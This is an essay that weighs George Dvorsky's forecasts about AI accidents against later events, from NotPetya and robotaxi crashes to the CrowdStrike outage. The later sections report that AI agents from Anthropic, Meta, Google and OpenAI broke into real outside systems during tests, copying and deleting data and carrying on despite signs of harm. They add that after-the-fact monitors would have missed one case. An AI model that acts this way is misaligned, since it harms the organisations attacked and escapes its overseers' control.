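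The headline is stronger than the article's evidence. Dvorsky writes that hackers are "probably" already using AI, "though it's hard to prove", and his experts disagreed. Brian Wallace of the security company Cylance said hackers had been using it for quite some time. Staffan Truvé of Recorded Future said they mostly had not, because simpler methods still worked. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as AI, since some experts included almost any automated attack. In a Cylance poll at a security conference that July, 62% of respondents expected criminals to use AI for attacks within a year.

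That dispute is over. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to hack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work and that only a few of the attacks succeeded.

Dvorsky ended with the bolder prediction that attackers' and defenders' tools would eventually become so fast and so hard to understand that both sides could only press "go" and hope for the best. In the campaign Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps, but the AI did most of the rest. Events are therefore moving in the direction he expected.

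### Preparing for dangerous AI

By 2018 Dvorsky was more concerned with superintelligence. In *How We Can Prepare Now for Catastrophically Dangerous AI*, which Gizmodo Australia also published, he calls the AI of the time "mostly harmless". He values work on narrow systems partly because solving their problems could teach people how to build more powerful systems that are safe. In 2013 he had expected people to learn this from a disaster.

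Dvorsky's example of a near-term danger is a fleet of self-driving cars under a central computer that sends them software updates and traffic advice. A hacker who broke into that computer could send malicious instructions to every car at once, which he says would be "a disaster on an epic scale". He adds, "Such is the threat of AI", but the hacker would cause this disaster, and the central connection would make it possible. Human-driven cars that accept updates over the internet have the same weakness.

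A hacker had already found such a weakness. In 2017 Jason Hughes got into the server that Tesla used to communicate with its cars and found that he could send commands to any of them. He told the company, which fixed the problem and paid him $50,000. In September 2022 attackers who broke into Yandex's taxi service sent dozens of drivers to the same address in Moscow, causing a traffic jam. Nobody is known to have used a hacked fleet to cause deaths on the scale Dvorsky imagined, but Hughes's discovery makes the idea more than speculation.

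The article is much more specific about remedies than the 2013 one. Dvorsky suggests that companies appoint a "Chief Safety Officer" to oversee dangerous technology. A few AI companies have created similar posts, such as Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Officer", who oversees its safety policy. Such an officer still works for a company that wants to release products, so the post's effectiveness depends on the officer's power to say no.

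He also proposes an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel would set and enforce standards, advise developers who feared that their work was dangerous, and decide which discoveries should stay secret. That goes far beyond the role of the IPCC, which assesses research but has no enforcement powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. It is closer to the IPCC than to Dvorsky's proposal because it can only report on the evidence. Its mandate also excludes military uses.

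In 2013, Dvorsky offered no remedy for systems that their makers can't explain. He later called for AI that can explain its decisions, and mentioned a $6.5 million grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to Oregon State University for work on the problem. Researchers have since made progress but have not solved it.

### Forecasts for the 2020s

At the end of 2019 Dvorsky collected predictions for the coming decade in Gizmodo's *The Most Futuristic Developments We Can Expect in the Next 10 Years*. He expected AI to become harder to explain and to make more decisions without people, "potentially leading to huge problems and possibly even large scale disasters". This was much earlier than his 2013 prediction, which placed the first AI catastrophe several decades away, although he hedged the new date heavily and did not mention the change. By December 2026 no system that nobody could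 explain had caused a disaster on that scale. The known failures, including crashes of self-driving cars and AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems, had been smaller.

He also thought it "highly unlikely" that AGI would appear during the 2020s, though he would not rule it out. Today's chatbots easily meet the first part of his definition of AGI, which is a broad range of capabilities instead of a single skill such as chess. The second part is similarity to human intelligence in adaptability, flexibility and power, and whether AI will reach that in the three years left of the decade is still an open question. "Highly unlikely" now looks too confident, since some leading researchers expect AGI before 2030.

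Dvorsky also forecast that a drone, remotely operated or perhaps autonomous, might for the first time assassinate a senior politician or other important public figure. Taken literally, this came true almost at once. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad, though drone strikes had killed important people before. Dvorsky probably had something else in mind, because he was responding to a comment about militant cults with home-made drone bombs. An attack in November 2021 was closer to that. Drones carrying explosives hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. People chose the target in both cases, so neither was an AI accident.

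Dvorsky was right that public alarm about AI would grow. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. He also expected people to compare this awareness with the environmental movement. That prediction is harder to judge, because telling a pollster you are worried takes much less commitment than joining a campaign. His prediction that autonomous weapons would become a contentious issue was safe, because governments had already been arguing about them for five years.

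The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, told Dvorsky that interest in automation moves in long cycles and that the latest was near its peak. He expected the 2020s to bring less investment and media attention, with fewer AI conferences, start-ups and students, and the next peak to come around 2050. He briefly seemed to be right when private investment in AI fell by about a quarter in 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing for AI. Hanson's "easy prediction" has been badly wrong so far, though a crash could still come before 2030.

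### Greg Fish's criticism

Greg Fish, a software developer and blogger, had already argued with Dvorsky about AI on a science programme. In 2016 he attacked Dvorsky's grasp of the technology in the Weird Things post *when every myth you’re trying to debunk isn’t actually wrong…*. The post answered Dvorsky's Gizmodo article *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, which tried to correct common misconceptions, mostly about human-level AI and superintelligence. Fish does not discuss Dvorsky's 2013 article.

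Fish's main complaint is that Dvorsky credits software with abilities, and even "a certain sentience", that it lacks. He had a point about abilities. Dvorsky claimed that computers already matched or exceeded people in conversation, which was plainly false in 2016, and he treated success at chess, Go and trading as a sign that human-like intelligence was coming. Fish replied that these tasks have fixed rules and clear answers, and that the programs fail when given a different task. The charge about sentience is unfair, because Dvorsky says outright that a machine could be very intelligent without being conscious.

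None of this weakens the 2013 argument, which doesn't assume that AI has a humanlike mind. An automated grid controller can cause a blackout without understanding what electricity is for. Fish's point that narrow systems fail outside their training even supports Dvorsky's view that such systems lack common sense.

Fish also objects that Dvorsky ignores the programmers. He argues that people write software to beat other people, and that saying a machine won is like praising a hockey puck for getting past the goalie. This criticism applies to the 2013 article. Its account of the Flash Crash, for instance, left out the company behind the big sell order. Describing an accident as something a machine did makes it easy to miss the person who gave the machine a bad instruction, and therefore the simplest way to prevent another accident.

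Dvorsky and Fish were partly talking about different things when they discussed switching AI off. Dvorsky wrote in a 2016 article that people could not stop a superintelligence that did not want to be stopped. Fish doubts that anyone will build a system that intelligent. Neither point settles the 2013 worry that people might switch off a narrow system too late.

Fish ended by predicting that AI was on track to be "a glorified calculator, search engine, and workflow supervisor" that could help people test speculative ideas but do little other original thinking. "Workflow supervisor" fairly describes some of what AI agents do today. The rest of the forecast now looks wrong, because AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

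## Accidents in infrastructure, vehicles and AI agents, 2013 to 2026

Dvorsky's 2013 list of possible disasters included a "propagating blight" of self-copying code, autonomous vehicles that go wrong, and failures of vital infrastructure. By the end of 2025, all of these had happened in some form. But the most costly cases did not involve AI, and the accidents that did were small.

### NotPetya, 2017

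On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya began spreading from Ukraine to companies around the world. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* describes how it reached the Danish shipping group Maersk. The attackers had taken over a Ukrainian accounting software company's server. When Maersk's Odessa office installed an update from that company, the program spread across the group's whole network. Maersk contained it by shutting down many of its systems, and its shipping line briefly could not take new electronic bookings on them.

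Maersk's results statement, reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, put the cost at $250–300 million. Three other victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, went about a week without the computers it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage in the billions of dollars. The six officers charged have not stood trial.

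This is the closest match so far to Dvorsky's blight, but it was a deliberate attack and the program contained no AI.

### Two self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour it would cover more than 110 metres in that time, which is more than enough distance to stop. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

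Uber had left emergency braking to the human operator and switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

Drivers know that people cross roads where they shouldn't, so the case supports Dvorsky's point about common sense. It is weaker evidence for his point about speed, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

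The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi could not avoid hitting her, but its software then failed. Cruise explained that the system misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. The system had also failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

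To contain the problem, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company halted its operations nationwide. The federal regulator NHTSA recorded a recall covering 950 vehicles. Cruise's managers had made matters worse when they briefed officials the day after the crash. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but the briefers relied on a video to show it and never mentioned it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

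Cruise also dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars. The company created the post of Chief Safety Officer, which Dvorsky had recommended to technology companies in 2018. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### A faulty update and a blackout

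CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget reported that many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies.

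CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software: one was written to read 21 pieces of information, but the other supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule the company sent out accepted anything in the 21st place. The July update contained the first rule that checked it, so computers tried to read data that wasn't there. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because it was also written for 21 pieces. The company had no staged rollout to try updates of this type on a few machines first.

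CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The Morris worm had similarly blocked its own remedy. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike's product uses AI, but the company describes the type of update that failed as "separate and distinct" from it. The outage is strong evidence that infrastructure was already brittle two decades before Dvorsky expected, but it provides almost no evidence about narrow AI.

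On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis made the disruption worse. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

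Queues of this kind can fail suddenly. If the workers can answer ten requests a minute and nine arrive, nobody waits long. If fifteen arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are standing in the road.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator the real figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for ordinary reasons such as congestion. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), says that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only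 829 cars in the area, so the report probably confused stops with cars.

According to the same account, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative had told the regulator of a "small number of instances" of obstruction.

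Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the driving software. That is fair but incomplete, because Stanford CIS also points to a design problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator called for rules requiring backup remote staff. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out.

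Dvorsky feared machines that act before people can step in. These cars did nothing until people stepped in, and there were not enough people.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by reviewing 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. It added a fourth in September. All four happened during security exercises built by an outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

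Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

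Anthropic first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The evidence for the first is quite persuasive. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident, without the history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

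This differs from the problem with Dvorsky's robots, which lacked the common sense to recognise an absurd instruction. Mythos 5 could read the signs correctly when no task depended on the answer, so more knowledge of the world would not obviously help. Opus 4.7 was closer to Dvorsky's robots. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned that assumption.

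These were also general-purpose models, not the narrow systems Dvorsky blamed, and their breadth did not prevent the mistake.

People also had time to intervene, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, but nobody did. The Opus 4.6 case took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The company then tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. This supports Dvorsky's worry about unnoticed errors better than anything Watson did. Anthropic's live monitors did reliably catch such behaviour in tests.

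The configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model also took unauthorised actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from this, partly because the models said, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

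Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its Gemini model had done the same to three companies.

The most politically sensitive case involved an OpenAI agent that breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

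### The outages of November 2026

After such a year, people were ready to suspect AI when things broke. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. On the surface, these failures looked a lot like the interconnected collapse in Dvorsky's article.

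The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that there had been a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. It has been finding security flaws faster than before, so organisations are hurrying to patch them, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

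Dvorsky did not foresee that an accident could happen because an AI did its job well and people struggled to keep up with the results. The CrowdStrike update showed that security fixes could cause huge outages even before AI added to the pressure.

### A threshold for catastrophe

Dvorsky's article sets no threshold for a catastrophe, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) does. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Although the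 law defines a risk rather than an event, its figures can be used to judge whether an accident was a catastrophe.

None of the events described here meets the law's criteria. NotPetya easily meets the cost requirement, and the CrowdStrike outage probably does if lost business counts as lost property, since the insurer Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion. But neither involved a frontier model. The Uber and Cruise accidents each had one victim. Anthropic's cases resemble the conduct described in the law, because the models attacked real systems with little oversight, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

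The definition also fits Dvorsky's argument poorly because it covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. If a narrow program running an electric grid blacked out half a continent, the law would not count it, even though Dvorsky had exactly that disaster in mind.

### Whether anyone heeded the call

Dvorsky expected the first catastrophe to serve as "a call to action". The incidents of 2026 drew a response even though they were not catastrophes. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds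 of an order to halt. That is too slow to stop a flash crash in a single share but fast enough for agents that work for hours, provided somebody notices the problem and gives the order.

Both companies also gave outsiders access. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR is also investigating the four break-ins under a separate agreement. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication. The Australian government was planning tougher action on AI by November, though it is too early to judge its effect.

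Dvorsky gave no reason to expect a reaction this fast. It is also mostly voluntary, and it did not work the first time, since OpenAI's model reached the internet about seven weeks after Anthropic had publicly disclosed the same basic problem.

The older accidents are another reason for caution because companies tend to fix the fault they have just found, which is not enough to prepare for a worse disaster. CrowdStrike introduced staged updates, and Waymo reprogrammed its cars to handle blackouts. Anthropic admits that it had not anticipated the 2026 incidents in its pre-release tests, which now cover them.

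### Capability or deployment

Most of these failures depended on people's decisions about how to use a system. Uber switched off a working brake, and Waymo relied on remote help that could not cope with a blackout. This fits the view of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly it has effects. They call society's resilience, its capacity to absorb failures and recover, the most neglected defence. On this view, enabling hospitals to work for a week without computers is worth at least as much as making a model better behaved.

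One objection is that the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google began inside tests, with no customer deployment involved. Careful decisions about deployment come too late if a model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. Kapoor and his co-authors could answer that isolating a test from the internet is also an organisational decision, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases.

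But the same mistake would have been harmless with a weaker model. Nobody needed to worry about what Watson might do with an open internet connection. As models become more capable, an ordinary configuration error can do more damage, so developers have to get more of the routine details right. Resilience still helps, because the affected organisations had no say in the tests and, in Australia's case, no warning for about three months.
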